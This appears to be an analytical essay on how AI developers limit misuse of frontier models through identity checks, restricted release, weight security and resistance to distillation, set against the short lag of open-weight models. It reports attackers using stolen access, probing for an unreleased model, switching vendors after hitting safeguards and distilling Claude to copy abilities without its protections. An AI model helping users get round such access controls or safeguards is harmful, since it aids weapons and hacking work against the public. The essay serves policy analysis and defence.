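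Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. Anthropic can require a customer to prove their identity if it sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. If the customer fails the check, Anthropic bans the account. These checks do little against an attacker who has stolen a legitimate customer's access, because the activity appears to come from that customer. The French-speaking activist, for example, used stolen access to run a campaign for a month.

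Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone at those institutions would stop many more harmless projects than dangerous ones. For advanced biology, however, Anthropic sees no safe alternative to checking who users are and where they work.

### Keeping the strongest models from most users

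Restricted release has the most encouraging record. Attackers in Anthropic's report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable or Mythos models, apart from one distillation case. These models have stronger safeguards or are available only to selected customers.

Several attackers tried to use better models and failed. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu ended up using two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters blocked the work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the models gave this researcher limited, mostly clerical help. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and none of them worked.

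These failures are weaker evidence about the strongest attackers. Fable and Mythos were available for only part of the period, Mythos had far fewer users, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Neither the bird flu researcher nor the criminal showed any sign of having the support a major intelligence agency would give a top-priority operation.

A restriction can also lead an attacker to switch to another company's model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. One company's safeguards therefore protect the public much better if its closest competitors have similar ones.

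### Protecting weights from states

None of these controls would stop an attacker who had stolen the weights. RAND judged that SL5, its highest security level, was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic (2026) cited this judgement in February 2026 to explain why it had rewritten its scaling policy. When it wrote the original in 2023, Anthropic recognised that it would probably struggle alone to stop states from misusing its models. It hoped that by the time its models were dangerous enough to need such protection, the risks would be obvious and governments would help.

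Two and a half years later, Anthropic thought this had mostly not happened. It could not clearly tell from its tests whether models had crossed the thresholds, which weakened its case for joint action. American politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined its highest safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it decided this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it separated what it planned to do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

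RAND's judgement supports only part of this reasoning. SL5 is about stopping the most determined thieves, so its difficulty doesn't show that a company can't reach SL4 or hinder state officers who open ordinary accounts. A company could also delay any model that would need SL5, instead of changing the policy that required that protection. Anthropic would answer that one company's delay achieves little if its competitors continue. That may be true, but it is an argument about competition rather than about whether SL5 is possible.

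There is little public evidence of progress towards SL5 since then. Anthropic plans "moonshot" security research and AI that searches the company's development records for threats, but these are public goals rather than firm commitments. Its July 2026 policy still recommended only roughly SL4 security, even for models that could automate AI research.

State-backed hacking groups had not breached frontier models by February 2026, according to Google findings reported in Security Affairs' article *Google*. This is reassuring, but a competent spy agency would try to hide any theft of model weights.

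Even if a developer protects a model's weights perfectly, attackers can copy many of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The new model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to one distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic's research also found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

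### How long a lead lasts

A developer's controls apply only to its own models, and open-weight models are catching up quickly. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models. In July Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber abilities. Zhang had earlier cited a lag of six months to a year.

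Suppose a company released a powerful hacking model in January and allowed only vetted customers to use it. If the British estimate held, a model with similar abilities would become available for anyone to download sometime between May and August. A banned customer could switch to that model without an identity check, and a spy agency would have much less reason to steal the original. Even expensive protection of the original's weights would have delayed the spread of those abilities by only a few months.

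These estimates depend on which tests were used. An open-weight model might match a closed model on most hacking tasks but still be worse at the few that matter to a particular attacker. The lag could also be different for biological work.

Strong attackers' choices suggest that commercial models' lead has some value to them. A researcher with links to the Chinese military ran a private model alongside Claude while designing software to plan attacks on air defences. The Malian consultant used Claude to build a system that runs on local models. Both risked exposure by using a commercial model, presumably because it was better or more convenient for some of the work.

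The benefit of a few months' delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. A software company can find and repair many flaws in four months, especially if it can use the best hacking model before criminals do. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. Delay also matters less to a patient attacker. A four-month delay might lead a criminal group to choose another crime, but it would lengthen a five-year state weapons programme by less than 7%.

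Developers can influence the length of the delay by choosing whether to publish their own weights and by making distillation harder. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, release open-weight models. If they keep up largely through distillation, preventing it would lengthen the delay and give every other safeguard more time to work.
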